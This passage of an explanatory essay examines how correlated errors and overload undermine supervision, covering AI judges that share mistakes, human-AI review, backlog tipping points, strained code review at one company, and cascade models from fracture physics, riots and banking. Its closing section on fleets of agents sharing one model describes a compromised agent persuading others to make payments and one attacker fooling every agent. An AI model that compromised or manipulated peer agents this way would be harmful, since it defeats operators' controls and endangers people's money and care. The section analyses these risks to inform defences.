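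These figures show that when two models are both wrong, they tend to be wrong in the same way. For a pass-or-fail check, how often two models are wrong about the same case matters more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. The models judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each was correct 91% to 93% of the time, but when one erred, another made the same error 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected of independent judges. The majority was wrong on about 7% of the pairs, compared with about 2% expected from three independent judges of the same accuracy. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a shared fraction of roughly 0.6, far above the engineers' 0.1.

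Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges, which for n judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten judges built from smaller open models had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. A mixture of strong and weak models shared fewer errors but was less accurate overall. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

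The 0.56 may be too high, because if some of the reference answers were wrong, good judges would all disagree with them and appear to err together. Hossain and colleagues found that mislabelled pairs hardly changed the result for their ten smaller judges, which were wrong on more than a third of pairs. For models that are wrong on only 8%, a few mislabelled pairs could account for a fair part of the overlap.

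*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows that shared errors can make a whole panel wrong at once. Nine models from seven families decided how one sentence related to another in 1,000 cases, each also labelled by 100 people. All nine were right on 290 cases and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on fewer than one. As in the short-staffed hospital, the average was ordinary, but there were more very good and very bad results than independent errors would produce. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right only 91% of the time. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the 51 cases may be defensible readings. But Kohli found that the difficulty of the cases, measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

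*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports less overlap. Three leading models, checking AI agents' work against a list of requirements, shared on average only 16% of their errors on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If these percentages are the errors two models share divided by all the errors either makes, the comparable figure for Hossain and colleagues' judges is about 47%. The lower figures could still exceed chance, since two independent checkers that are each wrong on 10% of cases would share only about 5% of their errors. But the lower figures suggest that overlap depends heavily on the task.

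A different model can therefore be worth using as a second reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by that model and one by a different model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the second model, so the gain may have come from the second model being a better reviewer. The records of the same-model reviews were incomplete, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

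### When a person checks alongside a model

People did not learn from the same training data as models, so people and models should share fewer errors than two models do. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 questions that arise in supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is safe or a statement is deceptive. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and a version of Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The correlation between the errors of people and models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

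Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. The probability that both miss the same error is m² + ρm(1 − m), where m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. That is 4% if the checkers are independent, about 10.6% at a correlation of 0.41 (a person and a model) and 13.6% at 0.60 (two models). Pairing the model with a person therefore lets fewer errors through than pairing it with another model, but still far more than pairing it with an independent checker would.

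The people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. Shi and colleagues found no rule that came close to that score. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence scores and pairings, and the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better source alone.

Panels that saw the model's suggestions shared more of its errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted panels were right 36.7% of the time, while panels that saw up to three candidate answers from the model were right only 20.6% of the time, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. The share of all questions on which both the panel and the model were wrong rose from 22% to about 27.5%. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, so something other than the suggestions may explain part of the difference. If the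 suggestions were responsible, they acted as a common cause, and anyone who looked only at the panels' overall accuracy would have missed it.

The results for forecasting are more pessimistic. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and of GPT-5-family models on questions about future events, compared with 0.22 on predictions of social-science results. Some of the 0.96 is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. They also asked the models to reason against the consensus or to anticipate human errors. Only one of these attempts made the correlation negative, which is their theory's condition for a person to gain safely from an AI of unknown quality.

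Medical diagnosis offers the best case for combining people and AI models. In *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues (2024) pooled diagnoses that physicians and language models had made separately. The study covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Mixed groups did better than physicians or models alone, and adding one model to a group of physicians, or one physician to a group of models, improved the results. The researchers attribute this to people and models making different kinds of errors.

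Pooling may have worked there and not for Shi and colleagues partly because the questions took different forms. A diagnosis can be wrong in hundreds of ways, so wrong answers are spread out while correct ones match, and counting votes can find the right one. When the only answers are "safe" and "unsafe", everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. Most supervisory checks also have only two outcomes, approval or refusal.

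## How can a growing backlog make supervision collapse?

A lapse can also make further lapses more likely by leaving work unfinished. A pharmacist with sixty prescriptions waiting is under more pressure than one with six, and if the pressure makes her slower or more careless, the backlog soon grows. Rudolph and Repenning's model, built from the Tenerife case, shows when such a backlog corrects itself and when it keeps growing.

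### Interruptions, stress and performance

The model concerns interruptions, which are unexpected events that stop people from finishing what they were doing and that they must deal with to survive, either physically or in their role. Rudolph and Repenning included only interruptions that people already know how to handle, to isolate the effect of quantity. They counted each one by the mental steps it takes to resolve. An experienced air traffic controller needs only a few steps to handle one more aircraft on approach, but many to handle an aircraft with serious mechanical trouble.

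Interruptions arrive, join a stock of pending ones, and leave when someone resolves them correctly:

change in pending interruptions = arrival rate − resolution rate

The larger the stock, the faster people have to work to clear it in the time they want. For the KLM crew, the desired time was one minute, and the normal pace was ten interruptions a minute. Stress is the pace people need divided by their normal pace:

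stress = (pending interruptions ÷ desired resolution time) ÷ normal resolution rate

With 15 interruptions pending, the crew's stress is 1.5. Some stress helps people resolve interruptions faster, but under more stress they lose track of what is pending, fixate on one explanation and make mistakes, so their resolution rate falls.

As long as more stress improves performance, the system corrects itself through *balancing feedback*. A burst of interruptions enlarges the backlog, people speed up, and the backlog shrinks again. Once more stress starts to lower performance, a larger backlog slows people down, which enlarges the backlog further through *reinforcing feedback*.

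If interruptions arrive at a steady rate, below the maximum rate at which people can resolve them, there are two levels of stress at which people resolve them exactly as fast as they arrive. The lower level is a stable equilibrium, because balancing feedback returns the system to it after a small disturbance. The higher level is the tipping point, an unstable equilibrium where a small disturbance in either direction grows.

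The tipping point lies beyond the peak of the performance curve. People who have just passed the peak are already slowing down, but they still clear work faster than it arrives, so the backlog shrinks and they recover. Past the tipping point, they clear work more slowly than it arrives. The backlog then grows, which slows them further, and the system collapses without any further push from outside.

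### What the simulations found

Rudolph and Repenning started the simulated system in its stable equilibrium and raised the arrival rate for one minute. After a 100% increase, the stock jumped, people worked faster, and the system returned to equilibrium. After a 120% increase, people again worked faster at first, but the stock kept growing and their performance began to fall. By about the seventh minute, minutes after the extra arrivals had stopped, people were resolving less than was arriving, and the system collapsed.

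Next, arrivals varied at random around an average of ten a minute. With a standard deviation of one, the system coped, even during a busy spell around the sixtieth minute. With a standard deviation of two, it ran for more than fifty minutes without trouble, but then the busy spell pushed it past the tipping point and it collapsed within a few minutes. Quiet minutes could not make up for busy ones, because they only returned the system to its usual state, while crossing the tipping point once was enough to make it collapse.

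One run shows little about a random process, so they ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variability, with standard deviations ranging from 10% to 50% of the average arrival rate. Average survival time fell roughly exponentially as variability grew. At the lowest level, which matches the run that coped, systems lasted between 78 and 15,000 minutes (more than ten days). The systems were identical and faced the same average load, so an observer could not have told from a quiet first hour which would last.

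All these collapses occurred in simulations. The figures of 100% and 120% depend on the curve that Rudolph and Repenning chose, so we should not expect to find them in a real cockpit. The simulations show that a system with this structure has a sharp threshold, and that a temporary rise in load can do lasting damage.

### How the safety margin shrinks

A simpler curve, chosen here only for illustration, shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that a team of reviewers can resolve at most 100 cases an hour, that their stress x is the number of cases waiting divided by 100, and that they resolve a share x(2 − x) of their maximum. They resolve nothing when x is 0, the most when x is 1, and nothing again when x is 2. If cases arrive at a share u of the maximum, the team keeps pace when

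x(2 − x) = u, which gives x = 1 ± √(1 − u)

The minus sign gives the stable equilibrium and the plus sign gives the tipping point. The distance between them is the team's safety margin.

| Arrivals per hour | Cases waiting, stable | Cases waiting, tipping point | Margin in stress | Sudden extra cases the team can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 150 | 1.0 | fewer than 100 |
| 96 | 80 | 120 | 0.4 | fewer than 40 |
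| 99 | 90 | 110 | 0.2 | fewer than 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | none |

A manager who raises the load from 75 to 96 cases an hour gets 28% more output, and the queue grows only from 50 to 80. The team had slack, as she may well conclude, but she has used up 60% of the margin, and three more cases an hour will halve what is left. At 100 cases an hour the two equilibria meet. Above 100 they disappear, and the team can't keep up at any level of stress. Mathematicians call this a *saddle-node bifurcation*.

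Rudolph and Repenning also used the shrinking margin to explain a disaster on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had about seven minutes to decide what the approaching aircraft was. They were also fighting gunboats, one of their guns had jammed, and their headphones sometimes carried a different message in each ear. On this account, they were already so close to the tipping point that one more ordinary demand was probably enough to push them past it. But as at Tenerife, nobody measured the crew's stress, so the case is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it.

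The same illustration shows hysteresis. Suppose the team is handling 75 cases an hour with 50 waiting, and arrivals rise to 105 an hour for ten hours. The queue reaches about 142, just short of the tipping point at 150. When arrivals return to 75, the team is still resolving 82 an hour, so the queue shrinks. If the surge lasts eleven hours, the queue reaches about 184 and the team is resolving only 29 an hour, so the queue keeps growing even after arrivals return to 75.

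The increase that caused the collapse was 30 cases an hour. To reverse it at once, the manager has to cut arrivals by more than 46 an hour below their normal level, or take about 35 cases out of the queue. She also has to be quick, because in another quarter of an hour the team will be resolving nothing. (Real teams seldom stop altogether, and that part is an artefact of the curve.)

In an ordinary queue, by contrast, the reviewers would work at a steady 100 cases an hour no matter how many were waiting. Eleven hours of arrivals at 105 an hour would put them 55 cases behind, and they would catch up in little over two hours once arrivals fell to 75 an hour. A backlog produces a tipping point only if it makes people work worse.

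### Do the assumptions hold?

The fall in performance comes from the *Yerkes-Dodson law*, named after two psychologists who in 1908 gave mice electric shocks of different strengths in a maze. Later researchers extended the curve to anxiety, motivation, memory and much else in people. Rudolph and Repenning acknowledge that critics doubt the result holds outside the original experiments and think a law applied to so many things must rest on vague concepts.

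They defend using the curve for two reasons. First, studies that fail to find it often look at chronic strains, such as an unclear job description, over weeks or months, while studies of tasks under severe time pressure tend to find it. Second, they define performance as the rate of *correct* responses, and many experiments on information overload have found that this rate rises and then falls. This defence is reasonable for a cockpit or a ship's control room, but poor for a review team whose workload doubles over a year, because the evidence for the curve is weakest for that slow kind of strain.

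They also assume that people discover errors immediately, so in the model an interruption that someone handles wrongly stays in the stock. That is roughly right for a misheard radio call, which the tower will repeat, but wrong for most supervision. A reviewer who passes a bad case without reading it gets it off her queue sooner than if she had checked it properly, so her lapse reduces the backlog, at least temporarily.

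The error may come back later. Suppose that the reviewers in the illustration receive 75 new cases an hour and wrongly pass a quarter of everything they handle, and that each wrongly passed case returns as a new one a month later. In the first month nothing looks wrong. In the second they receive about 94 cases an hour, in the third about 98, and the total then slowly approaches 100, where their safety margin is zero. A delay between error and discovery therefore prevents a collapse within the hour, but the returning cases can contribute to a later one, with no sign of this in the queue in the meantime.

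Rudolph and Repenning claim that any system has a tipping point if rising stress eventually makes performance fall. People can group similar interruptions, skim over details or deal with the most important interruptions first. Organisations can add staff, though extra staff also need coordinating. They argue that such measures move the tipping point further away but do not remove it.

A growing backlog makes supervision collapse only if it slows reviewers to below the rate at which cases arrive, and it might not. Take a team that can review 100 cases an hour but slows to 80 when the queue is long. If 75 cases arrive an hour, the team will always catch up eventually. If 90 arrive, it has a tipping point, because a long enough queue will slow it to below 90 and the backlog will then keep growing. Whether a real team has a tipping point depends on two things that few organisations have measured: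 how badly its members perform when overwhelmed, and how close to their limit they normally work.

### When AI output outgrows its reviewers

AI systems can make work arrive faster for people to check, and several authors argued in 2026 that human review will become a formality as a result. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) gives the condition for review to keep up as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the reviewer time each one takes, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, some items get no review or all of them get less.

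If load grows by a constant percentage g each year and capacity stays fixed at s times the initial load, load overtakes capacity after ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years. With load growing at 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. If capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, load still overtakes it eventually.

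Naito limits the argument to fields where errors do grave harm, no mechanical test can find them, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone may submit. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet these conditions, but a hospital department whose doctors use AI for diagnosis does not, because the hospital controls its own caseload. There is some evidence of growing pressure in Japan, where the patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. When promotions leave patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less valid.

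But Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the accompanying simulation uses ranges Naito assumed. The argument also describes a fixed limit rather than a tipping point. In the basic inequality, reviewers don't get worse as the backlog grows, so thorough review could resume if less work came in.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes something closer to feedback, which it calls *oversight saturation*. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, generate approval requests faster than people can consider them. Reviewers begin to trust the output too readily, then approve by reflex, and over time may lose the skills they need to judge it. If so, a period of overload would leave reviewers less able to supervise afterwards. Reid and colleagues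 warn that this can be under way long before any failure gets through. They analysed the risks but did not measure how often this happens.

One group has tried to build the reviewer's limits into the AI system. In *learning to defer*, a model decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a human expert. Designers usually assume that the expert is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replaced this assumption with a curve that rises during a short warm-up and then falls. After n cases, in the falling phase,

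accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

where m is the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway down and k sets how steep the fall is. Their system, FALCON, keeps count of the cases it has sent to the expert and learns when to stop relying on a tired one.

On a standard set of everyday images, FALCON averaged 74.0% accuracy across different divisions of labour between model and expert, compared with 71.0% for the best of four rival methods. On three other sets of images, its advantage was about 1 to 1.5 percentage points. When the methods could train on the expert's particular pattern of tiring, the advantage rose from 0.8 points for an expert who hardly tired to 5 points for one who tired quickly.

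Zhang and colleagues simulated all of these experts. They checked the simulation against real people only once, using a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms, with no warm-up. The fall was real, at least in that study, but modest. If a team's rate of correct decisions fell by the same proportion, about 15%, and then levelled off, the team would have a tipping point only if it normally worked above roughly 85% of its best pace. In both the simulation and the 1997 study, accuracy fell with the number of cases already read. Neither showed any effect of the number still waiting, and a runaway backlog would require that effect.

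### A company that doubled its output

The best measurements of overloaded review come from software. Programmers submit each change to a shared body of code as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month.

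Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. In the simulation, the system could absorb little more than a one-minute doubling of arrivals. At the company, the load rose over months and stayed high, yet the usual measures showed no breakdown. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

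The reviews themselves changed a great deal.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because volume tripled, these percentages mean that roughly nine times as many pull requests went without any human review as before. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers probably read less carefully because they had more to review, although a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say.

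This looks more like a fixed limit than a tipping point. The number of properly reviewed changes levelled off, whereas Rudolph and Repenning's curve predicts a fall past its peak. Naito's inequality would suggest such a plateau, although a company's own programmers are not an open crowd of submitters and automatic tests can catch some of their errors. Unlike the KLM crew, reviewers could also approve a change and move on. Late in the period, the company began to let AI tools review and approve some changes without human reviewers. He and colleagues therefore cannot show what would have happened if every change had still needed careful human review. They found that changes took longer from start to finish, and that the queue for substantive review never regained its earlier speed.

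Evidence from elsewhere is mostly consistent with this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The share of pull requests with a formal human review stayed at about 80% where there was no trace of AI use, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower where there was. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. An organisation that tracked only whether reviews took place would have missed most of that decline. Some of the decline may be harmless, if AI tools write longer code or catch the simple mistakes first.

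*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests written by four out of five AI agents drew more comments than human ones, even though developers merged them faster. Comparing changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues also found about 9% more human comments on the AI-written ones. These results fit a shortage of reviewers' time, which affects all code alike, better than they fit leniency towards AI-written code.

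It is still unclear whether quality suffered at the company. He and colleagues regard the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one, since reverts miss many defects and a company that merges more leniently will also report a healthy merge rate. They also checked whether errors came back as new work. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, but two weeks is a short time for a hidden defect to surface. By April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, while all pull requests had grown only 1.8-fold. It is not possible to tell from the records how many of those fixes were for old code and how many were for new code that nobody had read closely. If many were for new code, the reviewers' lapses were already adding to their workload.

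## How do lapses spread from one supervisor or institution to others?

A reviewer who falls behind makes more work for herself and can also affect her colleagues. They may have to take over her cases, they may build on something she wrongly approved, or they may see her skipping checks and start doing the same. Institutions also affect each other. For example, a bank that supervises its lending badly may be unable to repay other banks. Models exist for all of these effects, though researchers developed most of them to study other subjects, such as yarn, riots and epidemics.

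### When overloaded reviewers pass on their work

*Introduction to Critical Phenomena through the Fiber Bundle Model of Fracture* (2018) recounts that an engineer named Peirce introduced the *fibre-bundle model* to study the strength of cotton yarn, and that physicists took it up after 1989. In the model, many parallel fibres hold up a weight. Each fibre breaks at a different load, and when one breaks, the surviving fibres share the load it carried. Under a light weight, a few fibres break and the bundle holds. Above a critical weight, each round of breaks causes another until the whole bundle fails.

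Suppose 1,000 reviewers share a queue equally, and their capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 cases a day. A reviewer who gets more than she can handle stops working altogether, and the others take over her share. If 24,000 cases arrive each day, everyone starts with 24, which is too many for 240 of them. The other 760 then get about 32 cases each, and another 76 drop out. The remaining 684 get about 35 each. Fewer people drop out in each round, and the pool settles at 600 reviewers with 40 cases each.

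To put this generally, let σ be the load per original reviewer, on a scale where capacities run from 0 to 1, and let U be the share of reviewers still working. Each of them carries σ/U, and the share who can carry that much is 1 − σ/U. The pool therefore settles when

U = 1 − σ/U, which gives U = (1 + √(1 − 4σ)) / 2

| Cases per original reviewer | Reviewers still working, out of 1,000 | Cases each of them handles |
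|---|---|---|
| 10 | 887 | 11 |
| 16 | 800 | 20 |
| 21 | 700 | 30 |
| 24 | 600 | 40 |
| 25 | 500 | 50 |
| 26 | 0 | – |

Above σ = 0.25 the equation has no solution and nobody is left working. *Fiber Bundle model with Highly Disordered Breaking Thresholds* (2015) gives the same critical load for fibres with evenly spread strengths. A manager might mistake the collapse for a recovery while it is happening. At 26 cases per reviewer, 260 reviewers drop out in the first round but only about 20 in the seventh. The number then rises again, and the last reviewers drop out in the fourteenth round.

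The pool could handle 50,000 cases a day if everyone worked at full capacity, yet it collapses at just over 25,000. This is because, in the model, every reviewer gets the same number of cases regardless of capacity, and an overloaded reviewer stops working entirely. If overloaded reviewers instead did as many cases as they could and passed on only the rest, the pool could handle 26,000 cases with nobody doing more than 31. Cases would have to wait only once the total exceeded 50,000. The fibre-bundle model therefore describes reviewers who go on sick leave or resign better than reviewers who hand back the cases they have no time for.

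The spread of failure also depends on who takes over the work. The review *Statistical Physics of Fracture, Friction and Earthquake* (2011) points out that equal sharing ignores local differences in stress. Suppose the reviewers sit in a long row, and anyone who drops out passes her cases to the nearest working colleague on each side. At 24 cases each, a pool with a common queue survives. But if seven adjacent reviewers in the row drop out, the colleague at each end of the gap has her own 24 cases plus half of their 168. That makes 108, more than anyone can handle, so she drops out too, and the failure spreads to both ends of the row. A longer row is more likely to contain such a gap, so a larger department would be less safe. With a common queue, adding reviewers and cases in the same proportion barely changes the risk.

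### When one lapse triggers others

Errors can spread even when nobody is overloaded. A pharmacist wrongly approves a dose, a colleague copies it into a repeat prescription, and another colleague uses that prescription as a template. Mathematicians model such chains as a *branching process*, in which each lapse causes R further lapses on average. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first lapse, is

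1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This is the arithmetic behind the feedback example in the first section. The expected total is 2 lapses when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. In a hospital, a rise in R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds an average of half a lapse per chain, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

At R = 1, every chain still ends eventually, unless each lapse causes exactly one more, but very long chains are likely enough to make the expected total infinite. Above 1, a chain can go on forever. If the number of further lapses each lapse causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, the probability of this is about 18% at R = 1.1 and 31% at R = 1.2. A real chain would end eventually, because someone would notice or because the hospital has a finite number of prescriptions.

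A few investigations aren't enough to tell which kind of hospital this is, because most chains are small in both. Under the same Poisson assumption, 87% of chains stop at three lapses or fewer when R is 0.5, and 58% do when R is 0.99. At 0.99, a small number of very large chains bring the average up to 100 lapses.

R, the average number of further lapses that each lapse causes, depends on how many people a lapse reaches and how likely each is to repeat it. If a wrong approval reaches five colleagues and each has a 10% chance of repeating the error, R is 0.5. If new software shows every approval to fifty colleagues, that chance must fall to 1% to keep R at 0.5.

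### When reviewers copy each other

People also copy each other's behaviour. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described an imaginary crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person needs no others, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, the third joins those two, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, nobody joins the first person, so changing one member of the crowd reduces the riot from 100 people to one.

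The same could happen with 100 reviewers who each start skipping second readings once enough colleagues do. Knowing their average willingness to skip would barely help a manager predict how many will end up skipping.

Granovetter's crowd is a special case because it has exactly one person at each level. If each of the 100 people had a level chosen at random from 0 to 99, about 37% of crowds would have nobody willing to start, and fewer than 3% would end with everyone rioting. The example shows that a tiny difference can have an enormous effect, but complete chain reactions would be uncommon.

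The crowd members could all see each other, but most reviewers see only the people they work with. In 2002 Duncan Watts put the model on a network, and *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) sets out the rule. A few people start the behaviour. Everyone else adopts it if the fraction of their contacts who have adopted it exceeds their own threshold, and nobody who adopts it later stops. The process repeats until there are no new adopters.

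Suppose a reviewer starts skipping checks when more than 18% of her contacts do. If she has four contacts, one who skips is 25% of them, which is enough. If she has ten, one is only 10%, so it takes two. Watts called people *vulnerable* if a single contact is enough, a definition that *Local cascades induced global contagion* restates. One reviewer's bad habit can spread through a large part of the network if the vulnerable people form a large connected group. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives an approximate condition for this in a random network where everyone has the same threshold: the threshold must be below 1 divided by the average number of contacts. For a threshold of 18%, the average must be about five contacts or fewer. If the average is below one, the network breaks up into small groups and the habit can't spread far.

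Having more contacts helps a copied error spread because it reaches more people, but it can stop a bad habit from spreading because one bad example carries less weight. When some people are more easily led than others, a large cascade of imitation is possible under a wider range of conditions, because the few who are easily led can persuade the rest.

Watts's model is a theory of how imitation could spread lapses, with one small disturbance setting off a sudden cascade. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) notes that in real data on social spreading, behaviour sometimes reaches everyone in other ways, even where personal thresholds play a part. Some people also adopt a behaviour when none of their contacts have. For example, every nurse on a ward may have stopped double-checking because each was busy, not because they copied one another.

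### When institutions are exposed to each other's losses

When banks lend to each other, a lapse in supervision at one can harm the others. If a bank approves bad loans without proper checks and then cannot repay its debts, the banks that lent to it lose money, even if their own checks were sound. Economists have disagreed about whether more links between banks reduce the harm by sharing out the losses or increase it by spreading them to more banks.

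Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that whether spreading debts evenly among banks makes the system safer depends on the size of the loss. In their basic model, banks of equal size owe each other money but must first pay senior creditors, such as depositors and staff. In a normal year, each bank has some money left after paying them, which it can use to absorb losses. If one bank's loss is smaller than all the banks' spare money combined, the safest arrangement is for every bank to borrow equally from every other. If the loss is larger, that arrangement becomes one of the two most dangerous.

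The table shows how many of ten banks default when one of them suffers a loss, if each bank has $1 billion to spare and owes the others large sums.

| Loss at one bank | Each bank owes only the next in a ring | Two separate groups of five | Every bank owes every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| $7.5 billion | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| $11 billion | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of $1 billion, and one of them loses $7.5 billion. It is $6.5 billion short. If it owes the other nine equally, each loses about $0.7 billion and survives. If each bank instead owes only the next one in a ring, the next bank bears the whole $6.5 billion, absorbs $1 billion, and passes on the rest. If the initial loss is $11 billion, the shortfall is $10 billion, so nine equal creditors lose about $1.1 billion each and all default. Splitting the banks into two separate groups of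 five would save the five in the other group, but senior creditors would lose $6 billion instead of $1 billion.

The result also covers several smaller losses. If p banks each suffer a loss, the critical size of each is

n × (spare money per bank) / p

In a group of ten banks, the damage is the same if one bank loses $10 billion, two lose $5 billion each, or five lose $2 billion each. Several moderate failures of supervision can therefore do as much damage as one enormous failure if they happen at the same time, which is more likely if the banks use the same flawed model to approve loans.

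The sharp switch depends partly on the simplifying assumption that banks get nothing for investments they sell early. When Acemoglu and colleagues let banks sell part of an investment and recover some of its value, they found an intermediate range in which the fully linked network is neither the safest nor the most fragile. The switch becomes sharp again if banks have to sell the whole investment. Their model also starts with the loss, so it can't be used to work out how many lapses it takes to produce one.

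### Fleets of AI agents that share a model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the US Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), combines several of these ideas in a theory of AI agents. It considers a fleet of agents that run on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model. The paper, dated August 2026, is preliminary and gives the economists' own views, not the Federal Reserve's. They describe its numbers as illustrative.

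Their account of contagion uses *percolation theory*, which studies when random links join up into one large cluster. Each agent is linked to c others on average, through shared tools or passwords for example, and a fault crosses each link with probability q. The product β = cq plays the same role as R. Below 1, a fault reaches only a few agents, however large the fleet. Above 1, it may reach a fixed share S of the whole fleet, where

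S = 1 − e^(−βS)

This share, S, is 31% at β = 1.2, 64% at 1.6 and 80% at 2. In a large fleet, S is also the chance that a fault in one randomly chosen agent spreads this far, so at β = 1.2 about two-thirds of faults die out early.

An operator can reduce q by using different models, since a fault that affects one may not affect another. The operator can also divide the fleet into isolated segments. At β = 2, sixteen equal segments limit an outbreak to 5% of the fleet if it starts in only one segment, but an attacker who gets into all sixteen can still reach 80%.

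Agents can also persuade each other. A compromised agent may ask another to make a payment, and the second agent makes it with its own legitimate permissions. If technical links alone give β = 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, and an operator who had tested only the technical links would wrongly consider the fleet safe. The two figures can be added only if a persuaded agent then spreads the problem through both technical links and persuasion. If it can only persuade others, persuasion makes this fleet unsafe only when its own figure exceeds 1.

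A shared model can also cause harm without anything spreading. In the paper's example, each agent does 0.15 units of harm per episode on average through faults of its own. In 3% of episodes the shared model fails and every agent does one more unit. The average harm per agent is therefore 0.18. But regulators care more about bad outcomes, so Nagaraj and Lee look at the average over the worst 5% of episodes. In a large fleet, these include all the episodes in which the model fails, which make up three-fifths of them, and the result is

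0.15 + 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.75

Adding more agents would average out their separate faults, but the figure would never fall below 0.75. If each agent faced the same 3% risk independently, the figure would approach 0.18 as the fleet grew. The pharmacists' shared database illustrates the same point, which here applies to the size of the worst losses.

The paper's clinical example is a fleet of triage assistants that use one model and one electronic record system to recommend treatment, route patients and flag urgent cases. Contagion is weak because the assistants cannot easily corrupt each other. The main danger is an update, or a change in the kind of patients who arrive, that makes every assistant's judgement worse at once. Serious cases would then increase just as clinicians became too busy to overrule the assistants. Buying more assistants would not help. The paper recommends requiring a clinician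 to sign off high-risk decisions before anyone acts on them, or letting only a few assistants handle such decisions.

In the financial example, a fleet of trading or customer-service agents that can move money all share a model, so an attacker who finds a way to fool one can fool them all. They also share payment and trading systems, so one agent's bad transactions can change the others' exposure. For irrevocable transfers, Nagaraj and Lee recommend removing the agents' authority to make large ones and sending those through a separate process without AI agents.

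Their strongest conclusion is that monitoring and after-the-fact review cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm from a shared failure. This follows almost directly from assuming that review happens only after the harmful action. In their scheme, a reviewer who can stop a transfer before it leaves the bank counts as prevention. So does the clinician's sign-off, which works only if she examines the recommendation.

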